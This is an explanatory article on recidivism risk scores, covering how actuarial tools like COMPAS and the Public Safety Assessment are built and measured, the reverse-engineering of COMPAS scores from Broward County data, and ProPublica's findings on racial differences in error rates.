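# COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment compared with machine-learned models of recidivism

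## How recidivism risk scores are built and judged

Recidivism is reoffending by someone who has already been arrested or convicted. American courts and correctional agencies use numerical scores to estimate how likely it is. A score can influence whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and how closely an officer supervises a person years later. Two of the best-known sets of scores come from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a proprietary assessment from the company Northpointe, later Equivant, and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a published nine-factor tool funded by the foundation now called Arnold Ventures. Researchers use both as benchmarks for machine-learned prediction models, in which an algorithm chooses the factors and their weights from data.

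COMPAS and the PSA are actuarial tools, which estimate a person's risk from what happened to people with similar records in the past. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, likened the method to life insurance. An insurer tabulates deaths by age in a known population and applies those rates to new customers, and a parole actuary does the same with parole failures.

### From points tables to learned models

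The sociologist Hornell Hart proposed scoring parole candidates in 1923, and Ernest Burgess built such a score in 1928. Burgess sorted the records of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons by 21 items, including type of offence, number of associates and nationality. A man earned one point for each item on which his category had a lower violation rate than parolees overall. Burgess then counted the violators at each score and found that 1.5 percent of the men with 16 to 21 points had broken parole, compared with 76 percent of those with 2 to 4 points.

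Critics soon objected that this tally gave every item the same weight, regardless of how well it separated violators from the rest. Early tests of whether a more elaborate calculation predicted better gave mixed results. As Schuessler recounts, George Vold scored 1,192 Minnesota cases with and without weights and found that the two methods ranked people in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.92). Lloyd Ohlin later showed that 12 items predicted as efficiently as Burgess's 21. Bernard Kirby fitted weights statistically to data on 455 federal parolees and predicted slightly better than with arbitrary weights.

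Designs have since become more varied. The simplest tools still add up factors without weights, according to the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024). Others use regression, which fits a weight to each factor, and some recent ones use machine-learning methods such as boosted decision trees, which combine many small branching rules. The number of inputs ranges from fewer than ten to more than 100. Tools of all these types usually use fixed thresholds to convert the result into a category such as low, moderate or high risk.

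The inputs are either static or dynamic. Desmarais and Singh (2013), in *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings*, define static factors as historical or otherwise unchangeable characteristics, such as a criminal record, and dynamic factors as changeable ones, such as drug use. All 19 instruments in their review use static factors, and 15 also use dynamic ones. Treatment programmes can target dynamic factors, and a score that includes them can fall when a person's life improves. Employment is dynamic if a tool records a person's current job, but static if it records work history, as Louisiana's parole score, TIGER, does. TIGER also counts age at first arrest and earlier parole revocations. Route Fifty (2025) reported that the score includes nothing a prisoner has done in prison towards rehabilitation.

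### Which decision, and which outcome

Federal law presumes that a defendant will be released before trial unless the government shows that the defendant is a danger to the community or unlikely to return to court, and many states have a similar presumption. Pretrial tools therefore cover a short period and often estimate the risk of two outcomes, a new offence while the case is open and a failure to appear (FTA) at a hearing. The University of Michigan (2023) lists age, prior convictions, pending charges and substance use among their typical inputs. These tools also have a problem known as selective labels, because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved on release.

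At sentencing, the court has already settled guilt and considers the likelihood of recidivism among several factors when choosing a sentence within the legal range. Probation and parole agencies use scores to set supervision levels, release conditions and, in some systems, eligibility for early release. Evidence that a tool works at one of these stages does not necessarily apply to another, because the people differ, as does the length of time in which they could reoffend.

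Even within one stage, researchers may measure recidivism by counting new arrests, new charges or new convictions. Arrests include people whom prosecutors never charge or courts acquit, and they depend on where the police patrol. Convictions leave out offences that nobody solved or proved. The choice of measure changes the recidivism rate considerably. Desmarais and Singh cite figures, now old, in which police rearrested two-thirds of people within three years of their release from jail or prison, while half returned to jail or prison for a new crime or a parole violation.

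A longer follow-up period raises the measured recidivism rate because more people have time to reoffend. Many tools predict over one or three years. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) counted only new charges that led to conviction, over both six months and two years. Two studies of similar people may report recidivism rates of 30 percent and 50 percent because they use different definitions or follow-up periods.

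### Ten invented people

Suppose a tool gives ten people scores from 1 to 10, and a researcher checks two years later whom the police have arrested again.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | no | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

The most common measure in this field is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. In this example, four people reoffended and six did not, which makes 24 pairs. The people with scores 10 and 9 each outrank all six non-reoffenders, the person with score 7 outranks five, and the person with score 4 outranks three. So 20 of the 24 pairs are in the right order, an AUC of 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

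AUC is calculated without a cut-off, but an agency needs one to make yes-or-no decisions. If it flags everyone with a score of 6 or more, it flags five people, of whom three reoffend, and misses the reoffender with a score of 4. Its accuracy, the share of all ten people whom it sorts correctly, is 70 percent. Its false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags, is two of six, or 33 percent. Its false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom it misses, is one of four, or 25 percent. Raising the cut-off to 9 increases accuracy to 80 percent and reduces the false positive rate to zero, but the agency then misses half of the people who reoffend. The AUC is still 0.83 because the scores have not changed.

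Calibration is agreement between the stated risk and what happens. Say the tool's manual puts the risk at 20 percent for scores 1 to 5 and at 60 percent for scores 6 to 10. One of the five low scorers reoffended and three of the five high scorers did, so the tool is well calibrated. Had the manual put the risks at 40 and 80 percent, the ranking and the AUC would be exactly the same and every stated risk would be too high. Group calibration applies this check separately to, say, Black and white defendants, and asks whether a given score means the same risk in both groups. (Ten people are of course far too few to establish any of this in practice.)

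### When the outcome is rare

The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome, here four in ten. Predicting that nobody will reoffend would therefore be 60 percent accurate for this group. Parole researchers recognized this problem early. Schuessler called it almost axiomatic that a prediction table should make fewer errors than guessing from the overall rate, and described an index by Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan that measures the reduction in errors. Across 22 published tables, the average reduction was only 16 percent.

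Burgess's own table gives a similar result. About 285 of its 1,000 men broke parole, so predicting success for everyone would be wrong about 285 times. The groups with six points or fewer, 110 men in total, were the only ones in which most men broke parole. Predicting failure for those 110 and success for everyone else would be wrong about 243 times, or 15 percent less often. The violation rate ranged from 1.5 percent at one end of the table to 76 percent at the other, but the two end groups together held fewer than a tenth of the men.

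The problem is worse for violent crime because far fewer people commit it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 defendants, or 5 percent, will have a new violent arrest, and that a tool flags 70 percent of those 50 and 20 percent of the other 950. Treated as a two-level score, the flag has an AUC of 0.75, which would count as respectable. Yet of the 225 people it flags, 35 go on to a violent arrest and 190, or 84 percent, do not. The tool's overall accuracy is about 80 percent, compared with 95 percent for predicting that nobody will have a violent arrest.

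With a base rate of 40 percent and the same two error rates, 70 percent of the flagged people would reoffend. The tool ranks people equally well in both cases, and only the number of non-reoffenders it could flag by mistake differs. The violence flag is still useful, because the people it marks are about three times as likely as the average defendant to have a violent arrest. A manual that put their risk at 16 percent would be well calibrated, but a court that reads "high risk" as "will probably be violent" would overestimate that risk.

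### Testing on people the model has not seen

All of these measures make a model look better than it is when its makers test it on the same people whose records they used to build it. A flexible enough model can fit chance patterns in one sample, such as a run of reoffenders who happened to be 23 years old, but those patterns will not recur. Statisticians call this overfitting. To guard against it, developers usually split the records into training data, which the algorithm uses to select factors and weights, and test data, which they set aside until the model is final.

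Cross-validation makes fuller use of a limited sample. In the five-fold version, the researcher divides the people into five parts, trains a model on four and tests it on the fifth. The researcher repeats this until each part has been used once for testing, then averages the five results.

Parole researchers learned from experience that a risk score needs to be tested on people who weren't used to build it. In the 1930s Barkev Sanders built a table from 5,683 federal prisoners, and its violation rates changed steadily from one score to the next. Sanders then scored 2,838 people released in the following six months. Schuessler reports that the pattern among them was erratic and quite possibly due to chance.

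A random split can miss some weaknesses of that kind because the training and test data come from the same place and years. When Michael Hakeem checked a 1938 Illinois table against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, violation rates had dropped at every score, and the table's forecasts were too high by about 13 percent on average. Ohlin's remedy was to adjust the table every year using the newest results. A tool can also be less accurate when it is used in a new place. *Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)* tested a widely used Canadian tool on 131,899 Minnesota assessments and found weak-to-moderate predictive performance.

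### Complex models and secret ones

Outsiders can run such tests only if they have access to the tool. Wang and colleagues use the term "black box" for two different obstacles, complexity and secrecy. Nobody can follow how a model that averages hundreds of decision trees reached a particular score, even if the model and its code are entirely public. A company may also keep its formula secret, even if the formula is very short.

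Publishing a complex model makes it public but no easier to understand. An interpretable model, one whose whole calculation a person can read, helps a defendant only if its owner releases it. Secrecy also makes it hard to check for clerical mistakes, such as a wrong count of prior arrests. In the Computing Community Consortium's *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024), computing researchers argued that systems with proprietary workings, inputs, weights or data sources should play no role in pretrial detention, sentencing, parole or prison classification.

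### Michigan's 30 percent

Predictions are sometimes said to have improved without an explanation of how the improvement was measured. In October 2026 the Michigan Department of Corrections announced a new prisoner classification system, developed with the nonprofit technology organisation Recidiviz. The system assigns prisoners to security levels and does not score recidivism. The department expected it to improve predictions of future violence by about 30 percent, according to WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, pointed out that the announcement did not explain how the department had calculated that figure.

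News coverage focused more on whether the system was artificial intelligence. Knutsson (2026) reported in *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?* that it is a rules-based algorithm, and Recidiviz says it does not use AI to classify prisoners. Neither that label nor the 30 percent figure is much help in judging the system's quality. If the old system had an AUC of 0.60, a 30 percent rise would bring it to 0.78, a large gain. If the 30 percent applied only to the margin above guessing (0.50), the new AUC would be 0.63, a change staff would hardly notice. The figure might also mean 30 percent fewer errors at some cut-off, or 13 violent prisoners identified where the old system found 10.

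The reported goal had shifted further by December, when Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) gave it as a 30 percent cut in the risk of violence. That is a claim about prison safety, and it would hold only if staff acted on the predictions and their actions reduced violence. The pilot began on 1 December at selected men's prisons. The department says it will assess the tool's performance there before considering wider use, which will require it to choose a measure of performance.

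## COMPAS: what goes into its general and violent scores

Northpointe has published which facts about a person count toward its COMPAS risk scores, and in which direction, but it keeps the weights secret, so outsiders have to estimate how much each fact counts. The company describes the scores in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a manual for the staff who carry out assessments and read the results.

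COMPAS is a risk and needs assessment, and most of its questions concern needs. Its needs scales describe problems that a case manager might help with, such as debt, drug use or unstable housing, while its risk scales predict outcomes. Northpointe counted 41 scales in 2012, and Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, counts 43. The two main risk scales predict general and violent recidivism.

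### From answers to a decile

Scoring starts with a questionnaire of up to 137 items. Staff take the criminal history from official records and get much of the rest from an interview and the person's own answers. An agency can use only part of the questionnaire. Northpointe gives the example of a probation department that runs the violence and recidivism scales first and completes the full assessment only for people who score medium or high.

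The software combines related items into subscales, such as one for history of violence. It then multiplies several subscales and the person's age by weights and adds the results to get a raw score. Among the 7,381 people in Northpointe's comparison group, raw violent scores ranged from −4.06 to 1.85 and averaged −1.73. The software converts the raw score into a decile score from 1 to 10, which is easier for probation officers to use.

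To set the deciles, Northpointe ranked the raw scores of this reference group (which it calls the "norm group") and divided the ranking into ten roughly equal parts. The group came from more than 30,000 assessments that prisons, jails, and parole and probation offices made in 2004 and 2005. The table gives the highest raw score in each decile for the group as a whole.

| Decile | Violent scale | General scale |
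|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.90 | −1.30 |
| 2 | −2.50 | −0.90 |
| 3 | −2.20 | −0.70 |
| 4 | −2.00 | −0.40 |
| 5 | −1.70 | −0.20 |
| 6 | −1.50 | 0.00 |
| 7 | −1.20 | 0.20 |
| 8 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 9 | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

A violent raw score of −1.10, for example, falls in decile 8. The deciles hold similar numbers of people but cover very unequal ranges of raw scores. On the violent scale, decile 6 spans 0.2 points and decile 10 spans 2.5. Two people in decile 10 can have raw scores further apart than those of someone at the top of decile 1 and someone at the top of decile 9.

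For both recidivism scales, deciles 1 to 4 usually count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Other COMPAS scales have different bands. On the substance abuse scale, for example, a 5 is already in the top band, which Northpointe labels "highly probable".

A decile is a rank within a reference group. A decile of 4 means that about 30 percent of the group are in lower deciles and 60 percent are in higher ones. It does not mean a 40 percent chance of reoffending, or four times the risk of someone who scores 1. To estimate the probability of reoffending for a given score, researchers have to follow up people who received it.

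The rank also depends on who is in the reference group. Northpointe offered eight groups: prison and parole, jail, probation, and a composite of all three, each in a male and a female version. The default is the composite for the person's sex, but an agency can choose another. The company warns that if a reference group consists of very violent offenders, a low decile does not necessarily mean a low risk of violence.

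Some agencies build their own reference groups. On 25 January 2016 the Wisconsin Department of Corrections replaced the national groups with ones drawn from its own population, which it considered larger, more recent and better at capturing trends in the state. After the change, the same answers could have put someone in a different decile, or even a different band, than they would have the week before.

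### The violent score

Northpointe has published a formula for the violent raw score. It writes every weight simply as *w*; with a separate number for each, the formula is:

violent raw score = − (*w*₁ × age) − (*w*₂ × age at first arrest) + (*w*₃ × history of violence) + (*w*₄ × vocation and education problems) + (*w*₅ × history of noncompliance)

The minus signs mean that the score is lower for people who are older and for people who were older at their first arrest. The other three inputs are subscales, and higher values raise the score. History of violence covers fights in custody and earlier arrests for offences such as assault, weapons offences and sex offences. History of noncompliance counts events such as parole violations and new arrests while on probation. Vocation and education covers school grades, exclusion from school, current employment and how hard the person thinks it would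 be to find a job paying above the minimum wage.

*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) lists nine items for the violence subscale, five for noncompliance and twelve for vocation and education. Current age and age at first arrest bring the total to 28, which matches Northpointe's own count for the violent scale. A person can do little to change most of these items. Age at first arrest is fixed and a record of violence can only grow, so the main ways to lower the score are to find work, gain a qualification or get older.

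Northpointe illustrates the effect of age with an invented man of 51. His five earlier arrests, for assault, domestic violence, a violent property offence and a weapons offence, put him in the top decile for history of violence. But he was 33 at his first arrest and has no history of noncompliance, and his violent recidivism score is only 3. If he were 25 and had been 16 at his first arrest, Northpointe says, the score would jump to 8. (The example is a little loose, because Northpointe puts his vocational problems at decile 6 in one sentence and says he has none in another.)

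The current charge does not count. Northpointe says its research found that a current violent offence, unlike earlier ones, does not help to predict violent recidivism in general. Rudin and colleagues describe a defendant in Florida who was charged with kidnapping but had no earlier crimes, and who therefore received the lowest possible score. Northpointe recommends separate tools for people charged with domestic or sexual assault, for whom the details of the current offence do predict recidivism. It also advises staff to look closely at anyone whose violent score seems inconsistent with their history of violence, and to consider overriding the score.

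Northpointe developed the violent scale on a large sample of people on probation or awaiting a presentence report, and later adapted it for prisoners returning to the community. The predicted outcome was a new offence against a person, whether a misdemeanour or a felony.

### The general score and the pretrial scale

The contents of the general score are harder to determine, because Northpointe describes it in the guide only in words. Northpointe gives the primary factors as criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. Rudin and colleagues, working from later company documents, instead list the two ages and subscales for criminal involvement, substance abuse, and vocation and education. The criminal involvement subscale has four items, which count arrests, jail terms of 30 days or more, prison terms and probation sentences.

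The two lists agree on criminal history and drugs but little else. Northpointe counts 25 items in the general scale, whereas the three subscales and two ages on the other list add up to 28. Describing the general score as a known formula with secret weights therefore slightly overstates what is known. The violent score's inputs are public, but its weights and the way answers combine into each subscale remain secret.

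Neither score uses all 137 COMPAS items. In 2018 a study in *Science Advances* described COMPAS as having 137 inputs. The company, by then trading as Equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the great majority of those items are needs factors and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". It did not list the six. The figure makes sense if each subscale and each age counts as one input, which is how the violent formula comes to have five.

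The general scale originally predicted a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment. In its description, Northpointe does not specify whether an arrest alone counted or identify any development sample. Equivant says in its *Practitioner’s Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) that COMPAS Core, the standard version, is for men and women who are living in the community or have recently been removed from it.

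Northpointe made a separate scale for decisions about release before trial, which the general and violent scales were not designed for. The pretrial scale predicts failure to appear and new felony arrests. According to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), the company developed it using data on 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, who had taken the full COMPAS before trial and then been released, most under supervision. Northpointe's earlier manual, *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009), lists a failure-to-appear scale alongside the general and violent ones.

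Agencies do not always keep these uses separate. Broward County, Florida, gave thousands of defendants the general and violent assessments before trial. Its records became the main public source of COMPAS scores.

### Recovering the formula from Broward County's scores

Rudin and colleagues used those records to test the published formula. The county sheriff's office had released scores, including raw scores, for 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and the researchers used the 11,757 assessments from the pretrial stage. After adding probation records from the county clerk, they had all four items for criminal involvement, eight of the nine for history of violence and three of the five for noncompliance, but none of the items on work, education or drugs.

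Fitting a model to the scores would have been misleading because so many inputs were missing. For instance, if younger people tended to have more trouble finding work, the model's estimate of the effect of age would include some of the effect of unemployment. Instead, the researchers looked for people whose missing inputs were probably all zero.

Their method relies on the minus signs in the published formula, which lower the raw score as age and age at first arrest rise. Suppose someone is arrested for the first time at 40 and has no problems that add points on any subscale. That person's age at first arrest is as high as it can be, so nobody else aged 40 should have a lower raw score. People like this would form the lower edge of the points on a plot of raw score against age. If the formula were exact, that edge would be a straight line, because each extra year would subtract the same amount.

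The edge is a curve. The violent score's edge falls by about 0.205 points a year up to age 22, by 0.070 from 22 to 34, by 0.040 from 34 to 48 and by 0.026 after that, so a year of aging lowers the score about eight times as much at 20 as at 50. The general score's edge also curves, but less sharply, with the yearly drop shrinking from 0.056 points among the youngest to 0.021 among the oldest.

These slopes show how much youth alone can contribute. On the researchers' curve, an 18-year-old with nothing on any subscale has a violent raw score of about −1.9. By Northpointe's 2012 cut-points for the composite group, that is decile 5, in the medium band. A 30-year-old with an equally clean record would be in decile 1. On the general scale the same 18-year-old would be in decile 2. (Broward County may have used a different reference group, so its deciles could differ somewhat from these.)

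The argument assumes that at most ages the data include at least one person with the lowest possible value on every subscale. If everyone aged 40 had some trouble with work or drugs, the edge would be too high at that age, and a bend might appear where the formula has none. The researchers could confirm that the data included people with clean criminal records at most ages, but they had no data on work, education or drugs.

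They offer indirect evidence instead. Several people of the same age often shared the same lowest raw score, as many as seven in one case, which would be unlikely if each had a different mix of problems. The edge was also smooth, with fewer than ten outliers for each score. The county had assessed far more young people than old ones, which gave more chances to find an extreme score among the young. To check whether this alone caused the bend, the researchers limited each age to 150 people, and the curve hardly changed.

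Northpointe's hypothetical man provides a rough check on the Broward County curve. Making him 25 instead of 51, with an earlier first arrest, moved him from decile 3 to decile 8, a rise of between 1.0 and 1.5 points on the composite cut-points. The curve rises by 1.3 points between those two ages. The match is only approximate because almost everyone on the edge has a current age equal to their age at first arrest, so the curve shows only the combined effect of the two.

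#### Criminal history and race

The researchers then subtracted the age curve from each person's raw score and tried to explain the remainder. Criminal history explained little of it, even when they used flexible machine-learning methods such as random forests and boosted trees. They concluded that both scores depend only weakly on criminal history, but acknowledged that their records might be flawed or that the county might have counted some items differently.

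Race is not an input to either score, but it could still affect them through questions whose answers differ between racial groups, such as those on school and work. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in 2016 that Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants after allowing for age and criminal history. Its regression used three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45.

Grouping defendants into age bands is risky because the effect of age on the score is curved. The lower edge of the general score drops by almost 0.9 points between ages 25 and 45, more than one standard deviation in Northpointe's reference group. Black defendants in Broward County were also younger, with a median age of 27 at assessment compared with 33 for white defendants. A regression that puts everyone from 25 to 45 in one band can therefore attribute to race a difference that comes from age.

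Adding race to Rudin and colleagues' models of the remainder made little difference. The boosted-tree model's typical error fell from 0.521 to 0.506 for the general score and from 0.452 to 0.443 for the violent score. They hypothesize that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" once age and criminal history are taken into account.

The evidence supports that wording but nothing stronger. Adding race to the models reduced the error in all eight comparisons (four methods for each of the two scores), but only by 2 to 3 percent each. The models also predicted the scores poorly. An error of half a point on the general scale is enough to move someone in the middle of the range by about two deciles. The analysis does establish that ProPublica's regression could not show an effect of race separate from age.

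#### Long records and low scores

Rudin and colleagues also list people whose violent scores look far too low. One had 22 earlier arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, and scored 1. Another had 11 arrests and 22 charges and also scored 1. The researchers argue that nothing in the formula could offset records like these, so staff must have entered some inputs wrongly or left them out.

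Age could explain more of these cases than they allow. On their own curve, a 50-year-old with a clean record starts at about −4.2, and decile 1 ends at −2.90 on the composite cut-points, so criminal history and other problems could add about 1.3 points before the person reaches decile 2. The list of cases gives no ages, and some of the charges listed may belong to the current offence, which COMPAS does not count. The low scores are a good reason to check the files, but they do not prove a mistake.

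A parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez release after a COMPAS assessment that contained an error, which he noticed only afterwards. He could identify the wrong entry but could not show that it had changed the score, because the formula was secret.

### Northpointe's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for the company in *Setting the Record Straight* (2020). Rudin, Wang and Coker quoted parts of the reply and answered them in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020).

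On the shape of the age effect, Jackson and Mendoza said that the researchers had mistaken "a clearly informal description" for a complete technical one. They wrote that the guide was for practitioners and that explaining how the company transforms its variables was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues answered that the description was an equation, which practitioners and reporters could easily take literally too. In the passages quoted, the company defends the equation as a simplification and does not claim that the age effect is linear.

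The company's criticism was stronger on criminal history. COMPAS counts arrests, but the researchers had counted charges. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, the plot of the general score against criminal involvement had a clearer lower edge. They thought cleaner data might show how the score depends on a person's record. Their earlier finding that criminal history matters little was probably due in part to the data they had used.

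Jackson and Mendoza also objected to a test the researchers had used to show that age has no further effect once the curve is subtracted. The test compared models with and without current age, but both included age at first arrest, which is closely related to current age. The objection is fair, but it applies only to that test and not to the curve itself.

The reply also criticised the figure of 137 items, and Rudin and colleagues accepted that the violent score uses at most 26 of them. This weakens one of their arguments about typing errors, that even a 1 percent error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every questionnaire. At that rate, if errors are independent, about three-quarters of people would have at least one wrong entry among 137 items, but only about a quarter would have one among the 28 inputs to the violent score. That is still a lot of people, and a defendant would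 struggle to find the error or show its effect.

The two sides disagreed most about access. Jackson and Mendoza wrote that every agency that uses the tools already has "full access to all risk variables, logic, scoring processes". Rudin and colleagues pointed out that this access does not extend to the person being scored. A 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision requires presentence reports that contain a COMPAS score to warn the court that the company has withheld the weights as proprietary.

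The public evidence shows how many inputs the violent score has and makes it very likely that the score depends nonlinearly on age. The weight of criminal history is still unknown, and so is the role of the questions on work and education, where any indirect effect of race would most likely arise. Both would be easy to determine if the company published its weights. Rudin and colleagues understood in 2020 that the company was trying to make the model public under a patent, but Severson reports that the weights were still proprietary in January 2026.

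*Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, another commentary on the original article, agrees that transparency is fundamental but points out that a risk estimate is only one part of a decision. Even with every weight published, a judge would still have to decide how much risk justifies detention.

### Versions and users

COMPAS has several versions, and a result for one does not automatically apply to the others. The Michigan Department of Corrections' manual for presentence reports, *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017), has separate sections for the male, women's and youth assessments. New York has had its own probation version, whose recidivism scale predicts rearrest for any felony or misdemeanour within two years, according to the New York State Division of Criminal Justice Services' *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Needs Assessment Study*.

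In 2024 Equivant referred to two current versions, standard COMPAS and a shorter revision called COMPAS-R, in *Research, IRR, Norming, and Validation Studies*. In *Behind-the-Scenes*, the company says customers had asked for a tool whose item weights are "clear and easy to explain", and presents COMPAS-R as the answer. This suggests agencies can see the weights, but the page does not list any. Equivant was still offering risk and needs assessments to supervision agencies in August 2026.

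The company does not publish a list of users alongside these descriptions. In *Let's Connect the Dots*, also from 2024, it claims more than 100 supervision, inmate classification and assessment systems, including those of corrections departments in seven states. That total includes other software, so the number of agencies that use COMPAS could be considerably smaller.

The Wisconsin Department of Corrections says in its report for the 2025 fiscal year that it uses COMPAS from intake onwards to assess people's risk of reoffending and identify their needs, and that the results influence which programmes they enter and how it supervises them. In an undated presentation, *COMPAS*, the department tells staff that the tool does not predict specific crimes and should not decide whether someone goes to prison.

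The jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, uses COMPAS to help decide people's housing and security level. Staff assess people within 72 hours of admission, according to Severson's draft report. Of the 40,170 bookings in the study, which ran from April 2021 to December 2024, 41 percent led to a minimum-security classification, 55 percent to medium and 5 percent to maximum. Severson tested these classifications against misconduct inside the jail, so the results will provide little evidence of how well the general and violent scores predict recidivism after release.

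## How accurate COMPAS proved in Broward County

Broward County became the main test bed for COMPAS because Florida's open-records laws let journalists obtain the county's scores. The county, which includes Fort Lauderdale, began using the tool in May 2008. Two years later, Florida State University researchers working for the sheriff's office checked whether the scores predicted new arrests.

### The first validation

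Blomberg, Bales and colleagues (2010), in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, found no earlier study of how well COMPAS predicted arrests or missed hearings before trial. They matched 2009 assessments with jail records and followed 5,575 people the jail had released before trial. Half were Black, 42 percent were white and 86 percent were men. General recidivism meant any new arrest in the jail's booking records. Violent recidivism meant an arrest for murder, manslaughter, a sex offence, robbery, assault, battery or another crime involving harm or the threat of it.

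The table gives the percentage of people in each COMPAS band who had a new arrest.

| New arrest | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence, within 6 months | 11.3 | 25.3 | 42.1 |
| Any offence, within 12 months | 18.1 | 38.4 | 61.0 |
| Violent offence, within 6 months | 2.2 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Violent offence, within 12 months | 3.0 | 4.8 | 12.5 |

The 12-month rate of general recidivism rose with each decile score, from 12 percent at decile 1 to 64 percent at decile 9, then fell slightly to 62 percent at decile 10. Blomberg and colleagues did not calculate an AUC, but their counts for the three risk bands imply one of about 0.69. Rates within each band were similar for Black and white defendants. Among high scorers, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants had a new arrest within a year. Among low scorers, 18 percent of Black defendants and 19 percent of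 white defendants did.

The same risk band corresponded to different rearrest rates for women and men. In the medium band, 20 percent of women had a new arrest within a year, compared with 42 percent of men. Northpointe sells a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

The results for violent arrests are weaker. Seven in eight high scorers had no violent arrest within a year. The exact percentages are also unreliable, because the report's figures are inconsistent. The report gives an overall 12-month rate of 6.8 percent, but the rates for the three score bands imply 4.2 percent. It also gives low scorers a rate of 3.0 percent overall but at least 4.7 percent in every age group, which is impossible. The violent score still probably ranked people better than chance.

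There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. The 12-month results cover only 2,518 people because the booking data ended on 22 June 2010. Staff did not interview everyone, and those they missed included people likely to post bail quickly. The county also recommended electronic monitoring for people with the highest combined scores, which might have prevented some offences and exposed others.

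### ProPublica's two-year study

In May 2016, Angwin, Larson and two colleagues reported the results of a larger study for ProPublica in *Machine Bias*. They explained their method in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

ProPublica kept the 11,757 people assessed at the pretrial stage out of the 18,610 in the county's records for 2013 and 2014. It used names and dates of birth to find each person's criminal record up to 1 April 2016. It then removed people without a matching case and people it believed it could not follow for two years outside jail or prison. This left 7,214 people in the sample for general recidivism and 6,454 in the sample for violent recidivism.

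General recidivism meant a new offence within two years that led to a jail booking. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing did not count. The reporters classed recidivism as violent if the new offence met the FBI's definition, which covers murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

Angwin and colleagues treated a medium or high score, decile 5 or above, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. COMPAS predicted general recidivism for 3,317 people, 61 percent of whom had a new arrest. It predicted violent recidivism for 1,986 people, 20 percent of whom had a new violent arrest. They called the general score "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip" and the violent score "remarkably unreliable".

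### Why 20 percent is compatible with a moderate AUC

The two COMPAS scores sorted people almost equally well, according to ProPublica's tables. The general score flagged 63 percent of the people who were arrested again and 32 percent of those who were not, a ratio of 1.94. The violent score flagged 53 percent of the people who were later arrested for a violent offense and 28 percent of those who were not, a ratio of 1.89.

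The two samples had different base rates. In the general sample, 45 percent of people had a new arrest, while in the violent sample only 11 percent had a violent one. If the violent score had the same error rates in a group where 45 percent reoffended, 61 percent of the people it flagged would reoffend. The general score's figure is also 61 percent, so the rarity of violent arrests explains almost the whole gap between that and the violent score's actual 20 percent.

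Comparing COMPAS to a coin flip is misleading for the same reason. If a coin flip had decided which defendants were flagged, about 45 percent of those flagged would have been arrested again, and about 11 percent would have been arrested for a violent crime. Among those COMPAS flagged, the shares were 61 and 20 percent.

The AUC does not change with the base rate in this way. ProPublica calculated a related measure, concordance, which also accounts for when people reoffend. Concordance was 0.664 for the general score's ten deciles and 0.651 for the violent score. By Northpointe's rule of thumb, values between 0.60 and 0.70 indicate low to moderate accuracy.

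The definition of violence may also explain part of the 20 percent figure. The violent scale covers misdemeanours too, so if police rearrested a flagged defendant for simple assault, the prediction would be correct under the scale's own definition but wrong under the FBI's.

The violent flag is still not a safe basis for detention. A court that detained all 1,986 flagged people would have held 1,597 who had no violent arrest in the next two years, and released 347 of the 736 people who had one. Predicting that nobody would have a violent arrest would have been right for 89 percent of people, compared with 70 percent for COMPAS at this cut-off.

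### Error rates by race

ProPublica's most disputed finding was that COMPAS made different kinds of mistakes about Black and white defendants. All figures in the table are percentages.

| | Black, general | White, general | Black, violent | White, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51 | 39 | 14 | 9 |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 63 | 59 | 21 | 17 |
| False positive rate | 45 | 23 | 38 | 18 |
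| False negative rate | 28 | 48 | 38 | 63 |

Black defendants who had no new arrest were almost twice as likely as white ones to have had a medium or high score. White defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black ones to have had a low score. When the reporters counted only deciles 8 to 10 as a prediction of reoffending, the general score's false positive rates fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. This narrowed the gap in percentage points but increased the ratio between the two rates.

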